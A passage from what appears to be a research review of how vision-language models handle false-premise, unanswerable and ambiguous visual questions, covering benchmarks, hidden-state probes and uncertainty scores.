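- It may be out of the frame, like whatever is casting a shadow on the front edge of the blanket.
- The question may have a false premise, such as "What colors are the boots?" when nobody is wearing boots.

For the first two, Davis recommends replying that it isn't possible to tell, or "I can't judge" if a more perceptive viewer might be able to. For instance, someone else might work out from the way a woman is sitting whether she is barefoot. For a false premise, he recommends denying it and, where possible, clearing up the confusion: "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals."

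The stove with a burner outside the photo fits the second category. The windows fit it only if the asker means the whole room, which the question doesn't specify. The missing windows are also harder to notice than Davis's examples, because a photo of two windows may contain no trace of the other three, while a shadow on the blanket is a visible sign that something is missing. To reply carefully, the model has to rely on knowing that a photo rarely shows a whole room.

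### Questions about an absent object

Researchers have tested false premises far more than the other two cases. Davis describes two early efforts. Ray and colleagues (2016) paired photos with questions at random, so most of the questions had nothing to do with the photos. Mahendru and colleagues (2017) made the mismatch subtler by extracting the premise of a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and looking for a similar photo in which the ground was dry. VQA systems of the time generally had difficulty telling which photo the question suited. Mahendru and colleagues also trained a system to deny the premise with replies like "The ground is not wet."

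*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) divides tests of newer models into two groups. Some, like POPE (2023), use direct questions about whether an object is in the image. Others, like NOPE (2024), use questions about a detail of an absent object, so the model has to notice the absence without being prompted to. Some tests from 2025 make this harder by deleting an object from a photo and leaving the surroundings that make its presence plausible.

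*PVFH-Bench* uses the same 258 COCO photos for both kinds of question. For each photo, a model picked a visible object and a similar-looking absent one, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models, five of which the researchers also ran in a reasoning mode. The example questions are for a photo with a newspaper but no magazine or television.

| Question | Right reply | Average accuracy |
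|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Is the television in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no television | 72.8% |
| Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

The drop from 77.8% to 43.5% shows the effect of assuming the magazine is there instead of asking whether it is. Failure to recognize what is in the photo can't explain most of the drop. In reasoning mode, more than two-thirds of the errors on questions that assumed the object was present came from photos where the same model, asked directly, had correctly answered that it was absent.

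The researchers ran five models both with and without lengthy reasoning. Reasoning first lowered their average accuracy on the last kind of question from 60.9% to 40.2%. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no license plate but that it had to answer anyway. It then chose a "For Rent" sign as the nearest substitute and answered that the license plate was to the right. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, since it offers two options and neither is correct.

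Some of the errors are less serious than they appear from the scores. A person who asks where "the magazine" is in a photo of someone holding a newspaper has probably misnamed the newspaper, so the answer "in the lower half" gives them the location they wanted. The marking of mixed replies is also debatable. Seed-2.0-Lite often denied that the object was there but then gave the position of something similar. A second, stricter judge lowered its score on the hardest questions from 68.6% to 54.3%, largely because of such replies. Yet "There's no magazine, but there's a newspaper in the lower half" is the kind of correction that Davis recommends. The license plate error is more serious, because a user who is told where the plate is will believe that there is one.

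### Questions about things the photo doesn't show

Models seem less likely to decline a question when the photo doesn't show enough to answer it than when the question asks about something that isn't there. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, 17 of 18 models declined yes-or-no questions less often when the photo lacked spatial or physical evidence than when the question had a false premise. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 4% of the questions that lacked evidence and 60% of those with a false premise, and GPT-4o declined 26% and 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, declining 28% and 12%.

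This comparison applies only roughly to the stove and the windows. Zhu and colleagues define the spatial category to include hidden regions and things outside the frame, but their instructions for writing the questions cover only uncertain physical outcomes and positions, such as which of two cups is behind a plate.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) comes closer to the everyday case, with 926 unanswerable questions about unedited photos and as many answerable ones. Among the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail was too small or unclear in 52%, hidden by something in 44%, and extended beyond the frame in 11%. Only 9.5% involved an absent object. These categories overlap. The dataset excludes questions whose wording alone revealed whether they were answerable, so a model had to use the photo.

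When the researchers asked models 150 of the unanswerable questions without mentioning that some might have no answer, eight open models declined 11.4% of them on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. The same models almost never declined an answerable question. Since the researchers deliberately kept the hardest questions, these rates probably understate how often models would decline in ordinary use. A person checked 100 of the test questions and confirmed the labels of 93, so mislabelled questions can explain at most a small part of the result.

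In a more controlled experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Seeing Isn't Knowing*) hid an object and left everything else unchanged. They generated 3D rooms and placed furniture between the camera and a target object. The target was always the only object of its kind in the room, so the referent was clear. They then asked questions such as where the target was relative to another object, with "Cannot determine" among the options. That was the correct answer when less than 5% of the target was visible.

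When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5-mini chose the cautious answer in 8.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 21.1%, both below the 23.3% expected from random choice. GPT-4o did much better, at 63.6%, but it also had the lowest accuracy of the eight models when the evidence was sufficient (43.7%, against 66.2% for GPT-5-mini). It may therefore have been more cautious overall rather than better at recognizing when caution was needed. The models did well on questions about whether the target was visible, but had trouble applying that knowledge to questions worded as if it were visible, much as in *PVFH-Bench*.

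A model can often help most by asking for another photo. Zhang and colleagues tested this with scenes in which perspective made the smaller of two objects look larger. When they told GPT-5.4 to pick the most informative of five views, it succeeded 70.9% of the time. In a second task, it first saw only the misleading view and could succeed either by giving the true answer or by declining to answer and then picking a better view. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time.

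*OneScene-Bench* (2026) includes an extreme case in which models received 1,300 questions about a scene without any image of it. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never pointed out that they couldn't answer. Gemma-4-31B did so for 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and spatial reasoning, but for only 21 of the 700 counting questions. Counting depends heavily on scope, because the number of visible objects is only a minimum for the number present. A model that gives a count without an image is unlikely to mention that a photo shows only part of a shelf.

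### When the missing context isn't a matter of sight

Context can also be an image that settles an ambiguous sentence. *FOCUS* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use such images, with 2,000 pairs of text and image. For example, one pair matches "The boy held the cup and the pen. It is white." with a generated image in which one of the two objects is white. The model had to answer one question about each reading, and it got credit only if it answered both correctly.

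On ambiguous sentences that only an image can clarify, none of the six models reached 60%. CogVLM scored 59.7%, GPT-4o-mini 55.6% and LLaVA-NeXT 52.0%. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain these scores. When Zhou and colleagues asked the same questions about the image without the sentence, CogVLM scored 68.5% and LLaVA-NeXT 63.6%, so adding the sentence lowered their scores by roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini did better with the sentence than without it. Much of the difficulty was in answering paired questions consistently, as contradictory answers accounted for at least 88% of each model's failures.

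The most relevant test of missing context replaced the image with a blank one, which made "unsure" the right answer to both questions. The prompt allowed that answer. GPT-4o-mini gave it in 41.2% of cases, Qwen2-VL in 25.9% and LLaVA-NeXT in 3.1%, and the other three models never did. CogVLM, the best model at using the image, settled on one reading in about 42% of cases and contradicted itself in the rest. A user who asked only one of the two questions could not have noticed the contradiction.

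In FOCUS, the image supplies the information missing from the sentence, but Cao and colleagues studied questions whose answers depend on a place, time, custom or relationship that the image doesn't show. Their dataset, ContextClarify, has 266 such questions and 266 clear ones. Many are yes-or-no questions where a wrong answer could give false reassurance, such as "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?" An untrained model said yes, but the answer depends on the country.

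The researchers made the clear questions by adding the missing fact, so "Is this behavior legal?" became "Is this behavior legal in Germany?" They also made decoys by adding an irrelevant detail, such as "while wearing a blue jacket", which leaves the question as unclear as before. A model that treats every longer question as clear will get these decoys wrong.

Before training three small open models to ask for clarification, Cao and colleagues asked them whether each test question needed it. InternVL3-2B flagged none of the questions that did, Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged 43% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 38%. The published precision figures imply that the 3B model also flagged about 48% of the clear questions, so it did no better than chance. The 7B model flagged about 19% of the clear questions and was right on 60% of questions overall. The test set has only about 40 questions of each type, and the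 models are far from the strongest available. Training improved the results, but the earlier figures suggest that small models often can't identify which questions need clarification.

### What a test of unstated scope would look like

No published benchmark seems to address unstated scope itself. The closest work is the audit in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, but it concerns questions like where an animal lives, which could call for a country or a continent, and no object outside the frame would change the answer. *OpenView* (2025) requires models to infer what is plausibly outside the frame. This is useful for a robot, but it is nearly the opposite of telling a user that part of the room is out of sight.

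Researchers could build such a test by combining methods from the experiments above. They would keep the scene fixed and change only the view, as Zhang and colleagues did, and add versions of the question that state the missing information, as Cao and colleagues did. For example, the scene could be a room with five windows, one of them open. One photo would show all five windows, and the other would show only two closed ones.

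| Question | Photo of all five windows | Photo of two closed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Are the windows in this photo closed? | No, one is open | Yes |
| Are all the windows in this room closed? | No, one is open | Both visible ones are, but the photo may not show them all |
| Are the windows closed? | No, one is open | The two in the photo are closed, but there may be others |

The bottom row is the matched pair, with the same wording and only the view changed. The two rows above it help explain a failure. A model that says "yes" to the second question about the smaller photo has overlooked the limits of the view. If it handles that question well but says a plain "yes" to the third, it has assumed the narrow range without saying so.

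The test would also need rooms in which every window is closed, because otherwise a model could do well by answering "no" whenever it sees five windows. Also asking "Are any windows open?" would distinguish false reassurance from a general tendency to say "yes". For the smaller view, a crop of a wider photo or a generated room would work, but an ordinary COCO photo wouldn't, because nobody knows what was outside the frame.

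People should answer the same questions, as they did for RACQUET. Some may take "the windows" to mean those in the photo, which would make a plain "yes" a fair answer to the third question. People may also read the question differently when they learn that the asker is standing in the room and about to leave.

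## Do models detect ambiguity that their replies hide?

If a photo shows a red bus and a blue one and a model replies "The bus is red", the reply doesn't reveal what went wrong. The model may have missed the blue bus, registered both buses without connecting the second one to the question, or recognized the ambiguity and answered anyway. Jang and Kim told GPT-5 when to ask for clarification, but it still answered in most cases, which fits any of these explanations.

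The remedy depends on whether models detect the ambiguity. A model that does only needs to be encouraged to mention it, but one that doesn't will ask for clarification at the wrong times, even when its instructions strongly encourage asking. To find out whether models detect ambiguity, researchers have asked them if a question is ambiguous, read the reasoning they write before answering, and searched the numbers they compute internally for signs of it.

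### Asking the model outright

Chen and colleagues collected 5,500 questions for VQ-FocusAmbiguity, a dataset for studying focus ambiguity. Each question comes with outlines around the regions it could be about, and the 2,437 questions with more than one outline count as ambiguous. In one task, models say whether a question is ambiguous, and in the other, they locate all the regions it could be about.

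For the first task, the researchers gave each model a definition of ambiguity and told it to reply only "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". They also tried telling it to think step by step, giving it a four-step guide and adding two worked examples. The table shows the best result for three of the models. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions each model called ambiguous.

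| Model | Best prompt | Accuracy | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Think step by step | 69.6% | about 78% | about 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Four-step guide | 65.5% | about 78% | about 44% |
| InternVL2-76B | Think step by step | 56.7% | about 35% | about 22% |

InternVL2 did hardly better than a system that labelled every question unambiguous, which would score about 56%. GPT-4o flagged ambiguous questions more than twice as often as clear ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. But an assistant that relied on these flags would ask for clarification on a third of the clear questions.

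When GPT-4o was given one ambiguous and one clear worked example, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 60.0%, and it called 74% of all questions ambiguous. The examples included descriptions of the photos instead of the photos, so they may have drawn attention to the wording.

GPT-4o's false alarms also suggest that wording matters a good deal. About a fifth of the clear questions pair a photo of one prominent object with "What is this?" or a similar phrase. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did worse on these than on questions from any other source. The photo leaves little doubt about the referent, so the vague phrase probably led the models to answer "ambiguous".

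### Vague words and crowded scenes

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity in the words from ambiguity in the scene. Its test has 480 Japanese instructions, each with a photo from a robot's point of view. Some instructions are vague because they use a pronoun ("put it on the table") or leave out the object, which Japanese allows ("pass"). Others name the object, but the photo shows several that fit, such as two mugs for "pass me the mug".

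The researchers asked models whether each instruction was ambiguous. The table shows how often the two best models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, labeled instructions ambiguous.

| Type of instruction | Number | Qwen3-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an unclear pronoun | 61 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Leaves out the object | 58 | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Describes a property that several objects share | 55 | 54.5% | 52.7% |
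| Names a kind of object, and the photo shows several | 58 | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Clear | 248 | 5.6% | 14.1% |

"Pass me the mug," said when there are two mugs, is the closest match to "What color is the bus?", and the models missed most of the ambiguity in instructions like this. They flagged these instructions as ambiguous more often than clear ones, so the second mug had some effect. Of the three Japanese models tested, two called nearly every instruction ambiguous, and the other flagged about a third of the clear ones.

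The sample is small and consists of commands to a robot rather than questions. Still, the result adds to the doubts about AQuA, whose ambiguous questions mostly contain words like "this" or "it".

Part of the problem may be that the model has trouble telling similar objects apart. In a second experiment, Qwen3-VL had to draw a box around the object the speaker meant, first from the instruction alone and then with the preceding conversation. The conversation raised its accuracy by 60.3 percentage points when the instruction didn't mention the object, but by only 6.9 points, to 62.1%, when the photo showed several objects of the same kind. Some conversations were deliberately written to leave unclear which object the speaker meant, so 100% accuracy wasn't possible.

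### Locating every candidate

A model has to find an object before it can warn the user that the question might refer to it. The second task in VQ-FocusAmbiguity therefore requires a model to outline every region the question could be about. Ambiguous questions have four such regions on average.

Chen and colleagues tested GLaMM, a model that outlines objects from a text description, and two combinations of models. In one, GPT-4o described the candidates and GLaMM outlined them. In the other, Molmo pointed at the candidates and the Segment Anything Model turned the points into outlines. The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the regions and adds fewer spurious ones. The best results were 13.2 for GLaMM alone, 14.2 for GPT-4o with GLaMM, and 24.3 for Molmo with Segment Anything.

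A later paper, *Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, disputes both the outlines and the measure used to compute these poor scores. According to its audit, 33% of the ambiguous examples lack outlines for some of the valid regions. A system that finds all three bottles in such a photo loses points if the annotators outlined only two.

The objection to the measure is that it asks for more than the user needs. Chen and colleagues' scores depend on the overlap formula from *VQA Therapy*, which divides the shared area by the total area, so a system has to cover the whole object. The critics prefer a measure that doesn't require this. If P is the region that the system marks and G is the annotators' outline, it is

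area of (P ∩ G) / area of P

Suppose a system marks only the cap of a bottle, which takes up a tenth of the bottle's outline. The overlap formula gives 0.1 and the critics' measure gives 1. Marking the cap is enough to show the user which bottle the system picked. The same applies to Molmo with Segment Anything, which in one case outlined a duck's leg instead of the whole duck. Because a small mark can easily score 1, the critics add another measure that penalizes marks spreading over several competing candidates.

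The critique weakens the locating scores, which probably make the systems look worse than they are. It affects the yes-or-no results much less, because a question with three of its four candidates outlined still counts as ambiguous. The labels would be wrong only if the annotators had missed all but one of the candidates, and the 33% doesn't include such cases. Missing outlines also can't explain why GLaMM produced only one outline for every question.

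### Reasoning that mentions more than the answer

A model's written reasoning may show that it has found other possible referents even if its answer leaves them out. When Testoni and colleagues had models reason step by step about RACQUET's questions, 69% of GPT-4o's replies mentioned several referents, but no model acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. At least half of GPT-4o's replies therefore mentioned several referents but did not acknowledge the ambiguity in the final answer.

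Without this prompt, GPT-4o acknowledged the ambiguity in 43.3% of cases. Reasoning first may therefore have made its answers more misleading, perhaps because final answers tend to be short when they follow a chain of reasoning. Users would learn about the second bus if they read the whole reply, but not if an app showed them only the conclusion.

GPT-4o's reasoning is good evidence that it detected the other objects, but weaker evidence that it detected a problem with the question. A model that reasons step by step may mention two buses because it describes the scene before it answers, without detecting that the question could be about either.

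Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, varied the instructions to see what would make models use the candidates they find. They asked five models 457 ambiguous questions and 330 clear ones about COCO photos, and counted how often a model gave a single answer to an ambiguous question. They compared four conditions:

- The model received only the question.
- The model had to list the visible candidates before answering.
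- The photo had visual marks on it, but the model received no guidance on how to decide.
- The photo had the same marks, and the model had to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide how to reply.

| Model | Question only | List first | Marks only | Marks and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
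| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

Models gave a single answer more than 95% of the time when they weren't asked to list the candidates. When they had to list the candidates first, the rate ranged from 10% for Gemini to 85% for Mistral. Dai and colleagues overstate the problem in their summary, where they apply the 95% figure to models that correctly list the candidates. The 10% to 85% figures also don't separate replies that listed two cars and chose one from replies that listed only one car, so some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the model didn't detect the second car.

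The contrast between the last two columns is more convincing. For every model except Gemini, marks on the photo made little difference until the researchers added guidance, and then single answers fell to 12% or less. With this guidance, all five models also handled at least 99% of the clear questions correctly, so they hadn't just started to ask or list every time.

However, the guidance both makes the model check whether the referent is unique and presents listing and asking as acceptable replies, and either could account for the improvement. The marks may also make the ambiguity easier to detect than in an ordinary photo, since a model might only need to count them. The guidance also didn't work equally well everywhere. On 100 ambiguous questions about photos from another collection, Gemini still gave a single answer 38% of the time, compared with 25% when it only had to list the candidates.

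*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found a persistent gap between how well models reason about underspecified situations and how they respond to them. The missing license plate in *PVFH-Bench* is another example.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Ambiguity could also leave traces that never appear in writing. As a VLM processes a photo and a question, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as whether the question is ambiguous, from these numbers. If h is a hidden state, a typical probe computes

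P(ambiguous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to questions they have labelled as ambiguous or clear, leave the VLM unchanged, and test the probe on new questions. The probe can only weight the numbers and add them up, so if it does well, the information must be present in a form that is easy to extract.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) probed VLMs in this way in *Looking Beyond the One*. They found that the models' ordinary replies consistently under-reported ambiguity, although the hidden states contained signals of it. They then used these signals to decide when a model should answer for several regions of the photo, which produced more of the valid answers without an excessive number of invented ones. They conclude that models "internally recognize" ambiguity but often fail to express it.

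They call a question ambiguous if several regions of the image each support a valid answer, even if the referent is clear, as it was for most such questions in *VQA Therapy*. The probes may therefore have partly detected questions with several valid answers, not only questions that could be about several objects. In either case, a single answer can falsely reassure the user.

### What a successful probe leaves open

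A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with ambiguity, most likely the question's wording again. Riedler and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-VL that reached 93.8% accuracy on AQuA, compared with 83.7% for their text-only classifier. On questions from the dataset of Jian and colleagues, the probe reached 77.2% and the classifier 59.2%. Some of this gap of 10 to 18 points must come from the photos, or from subtler features of the wording that the classifier missed.

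The cleanest check would be to ask the same question, "What color is the bus?", about many photos, half with one bus and half with two, and see whether a probe can separate the two sets. But the probe might only be picking up the number of buses. To see whether the signal depends on what the user asked, researchers could add a question that is unambiguous in both sets, such as "How many buses are there?"

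A more basic limit is that a probe shows what information researchers can extract from a model, not whether the model uses it. A probe might recover the number of buses from the hidden states even if that number has no effect on the answer "red". *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) shows how to test whether a model uses information as well as whether it contains it.

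One study tested whether a model internally marks the object that a question is about. In the main experiments, each image contained a few coloured shapes, and the text came before the image. For a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?", a probe used the hidden states for one shape to predict whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy started near chance (50%) and rose in the middle and later layers. It stayed at chance when the researchers removed the question or replaced it with a description of the shapes or a mention of shapes that weren't there, so the probe was responding to the question and not just to the image.

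Song and colleagues then averaged the difference between an object's hidden states when the question was about it and when it wasn't, and added this difference to the hidden states of another object. If the question was "How many green shapes are there?" and the image contained one green shape, adding the difference to a blue cross could make the model answer "2". The intervention changed about 60% of the counting answers and nearly all the answers in two other tasks. A random change of the same size had less effect, so the model does use this internal mark. The intervention also worked on photos.

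This method could answer the question about the two buses directly. If the model marks both buses when the user asks about "the bus", it has found two candidates and discarded one later, but if it marks only the larger one, it selected a referent before it began to write. Song and colleagues didn't examine this, and they removed cluttered and ambiguous scenes from their set of photos. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what is needed, but only for text. It identifies a small set of a language model's units that help a probe detect ambiguous questions, then alters their activity to test whether the model switches from answering to abstaining.

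Models can also detect visual evidence without using it in their answers when a question is unambiguous. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. This general weakness in using visual evidence, in addition to any habit of giving one answer, may explain why a reply omits the second bus.

### How far the evidence agrees

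This evidence suggests that models detect ambiguity that their replies leave out. The best comparison comes from Riedler and colleagues, because it uses one model and one set of questions. When instructed to ask about ambiguous questions, Qwen3-VL responded appropriately to 63% of a balanced set from the dataset of Jian and colleagues, while the probe classified 77.2% of that set correctly. The comparison favors the probe, which had learned from 728 labelled examples which questions the annotators considered ambiguous, while the model had only an instruction. But this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the text classifier learned from the same examples and did worse than the model's replies.

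Estimates of how much ambiguity the models detect vary widely. Dai and colleagues' guided models were correct about nine times in ten, GPT-4o was correct seven times in ten on VQ-FocusAmbiguity, and Qwen3-VL detected only a third of the cases in which several identical objects fitted an instruction. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this spread. Marks on a photo and vague pronouns make ambiguity easier to detect, and the test with the lowest figure has neither.

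The claim that models detect ambiguity without mentioning it is therefore best supported when the wording itself signals the ambiguity, and least supported when a plain noun could refer to either of two similar objects. A system that asked for clarification whenever Qwen3-VL judged an instruction to be ambiguous would almost always catch "put it on the table" but would miss "pass me the mug" about two times out of three.

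## Do uncertainty scores warn the user?

When a model answers "The bus is red" without mentioning that the image also shows a blue one, an app could still warn the user with an uncertainty score, an estimate of how likely the reply is to be wrong. Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024), in *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, recommend showing users a confidence score so they can decide whether to trust a reply or ask another person. For unclear questions, an uncertainty score helps only if it rises when several objects fit the question, and the usual scores often don't rise in these cases.

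### Three common scores

The simplest score is stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

Token probability uses those internal probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the photo, the question and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

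p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ given t₁) × … × p(tₙ given t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Long answers tend to get low probability scores because they contain more tokens, and when the model could word an answer in several ways, the answer's probability is split among those wordings. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) notes that the makers of the leading commercial models may not release the probabilities, so developers often can't use this score with those models.

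Semantic entropy deals with the problem of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it for language models in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "ibuprofen" and "The medicine is ibuprofen" do in reply to the same question. If p_k is the share of group k, the entropy in bits is

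H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The original method calculates each group's share from the probabilities of the answers in it. If those probabilities aren't available, a developer can count the samples in each group instead.

Suppose a photo shows three medicine bottles and a model answers "What is the medicine?" ten times. Six answers say ibuprofen in various wordings, three say the antihistamine and one says the blood-pressure drug. The entropy is

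−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

The maximum score for three groups is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which occurs when the answers divide equally. A score of 1.30 would therefore be a useful warning.

### When all ten samples agree

Models tend to favour prominent objects, so all ten answers might describe the largest bottle. There would then be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. A photo of a single, clearly labelled bottle would get the same score.

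Repeated samples can all agree even if the model doesn't always describe the largest bottle. If it does so 95% of the time, ten independent samples will all describe that bottle with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other two scores are no more reliable. If the label is easy to read, "ibuprofen" may have a high token probability, and the model may output a confidence of 95%.

A more elaborate method has the model write several clarified versions of the question and answer each one. It then calculates

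entropy of all the answers together − average entropy of the answers to each version

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prove that this difference is zero whenever the model's answers follow the same distribution for every interpretation, however many there are. With the medicine bottles, this would happen if the model said "ibuprofen" whether it was asked about the left, middle or right bottle. That is less likely than the model giving ten identical answers to the original question, so the method should catch some cases that plain sampling misses.

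A score of zero can also be right, for example when all three bottles hold ibuprofen. Nahum and colleagues call this latent ambiguity and point out that it can still matter later in the conversation.

Experiments on text have shown this failure in practice. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. The five models they tested nearly always picked an interpretation of the vague question and answered it. Uncertainty scores were lower for these replies than for wrong answers to other questions.

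The researchers also measured how well 16 uncertainty scores picked out bad replies, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the vague questions to the single-answer ones lowered the average result for every score. The average fell from 0.589 to 0.444 for semantic entropy and from 0.611 to 0.422 for stated confidence.

Questions with several acceptable answers caused the opposite error. If someone asks for an example of a desert animal and N answers are equally good, a model may give each a probability of 1/N. Its samples will then disagree, which raises the uncertainty score, even though none of them is wrong. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether a question is ambiguous.

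*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects ambiguous trivia questions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy reached only 0.54, while a simple classifier using the model's hidden states reached 0.73. The hidden states therefore contained information about the ambiguity that hardly affected the spread of the model's answers.

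### Why good calibration can hide the problem

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. To measure this, Eisenschlos and colleagues sort answers into ten groups by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average is the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

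Calibration depends on what counts as correct. Suppose each photo in a test shows three bottles that hold different drugs, and the stored answer always names the drug in the largest bottle. A model that always describes the largest bottle, reads 95% of the labels correctly and states 95% confidence has a calibration error of zero. But if askers mean each bottle equally often, the model gives the answer they wanted only about 32% of the time. If the stored answers matched the bottle each asker meant, the model's calibration error would be about 63 percentage points.

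Storing more answers doesn't solve this problem. Eisenschlos and colleagues count a reply as correct if it matches any of up to ten stored answers. If the stored answers for a photo of two buses include both "red" and "blue", a model that answers "red" with 100% confidence looks perfectly calibrated on that question. To reveal the problem, the test would have to record which bus the asker meant, and VizWiz and the original VQA dataset don't include that information.

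### Testing the scores on real photos

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on nine VLMs, starting with questions from VizWiz. It compared 150 questions that had little wrong with them to three other groups: 150 with unclear photos, 150 with vague or incoherent wording, and 122 where the problem lay in how the question related to the photo. In the last group, 113 questions had an ambiguous reference and nine lacked the necessary visual evidence.

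Semantic entropy distinguished the group of 122 questions from the clean questions with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, much better than the 0.54 for trivia questions. The group was still the hardest of the three to detect for eight of the nine models. Its labels come from reasons that crowd workers selected for Bhattacharya and colleagues, who used "ambiguous" broadly, so some of its questions may have a clear referent.

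Part of this success may come from the length of the replies. Models often refuse to answer when a photo is unclear, and a refusal is usually longer than an answer such as "red". Gemma 4 12B refused 71% of the questions with unclear photos and 3% of those with clean photos. Reply length alone identified its unclear photos with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Users learn little from a score that mainly detects refusals, because they can already see a refusal in the reply.

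For the 122 questions with ambiguous references or missing evidence, Wang and colleagues also measured how well the scores performed after adjusting for reply length. The best sampling-based score reached 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So the scores contain some information about these questions beyond reply length, but not enough to rely on.

### A test where every valid answer is known

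Their most controlled experiment uses CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each scene comes with a full list of its objects and their properties, so the researchers could work out exactly which answers to a question were valid.

They made clear questions ambiguous by deleting words that described the object. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, for example, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" became "What shape is the metal object?" They made sure that at least two objects fitted the new description and that the answer differed between them.

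A score might rise just because the question had changed, so the researchers paired each ambiguous question with a control that still had one answer. In 85 of the 131 pairs, they made the control by deleting the same number of descriptive words as in the ambiguous question. In the other 46, they paraphrased the question.

The table shows how often uncertainty was higher for the ambiguous question than for the original, with ties counted as half. The other columns show how many percentage points higher this rate was than the rate for the controls. All figures are averages over four sampling-based scores, including semantic entropy.

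| Model | Uncertainty rose | Excess over control, all pairs | Excess over control, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9% | 27.9 points | 30.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.5% | 28.2 points | 30.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 22.0 points | 23.7 points |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, uncertainty rose 81.6% of the time, 26.9 points more than for the controls. Wang and colleagues excluded this result from their conclusions because the output limit had cut off most of the model's replies to the ambiguous questions.

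Sampling-based scores can therefore increase when the referent is ambiguous. However, some of the increase came from replies that already made the ambiguity clear to the user. For ambiguous questions about a property such as shape, 79% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sampled replies mentioned several objects, compared with 3% for the original questions. A user who reads "The cube is metal and so is the sphere" doesn't need a separate warning, so the score matters most when the reply mentions only one object.

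The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its main reply was cut off at the output limit for 25% of the ambiguous questions about properties and for none of the original questions. In the 50 pairs with no cut-off replies, the excess over the control was only 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from −8.6 to 23.5, so there may have been no effect.

An uncertainty score that reliably rises when the referent is unclear may still not work as a warning. The experiment compares the scores for two versions of a question about the same scene and counts any increase, however small. An app receives only one version, so whether it warns the user has to depend on whether that single score is high enough. The experiment doesn't show how often this would give the correct result.

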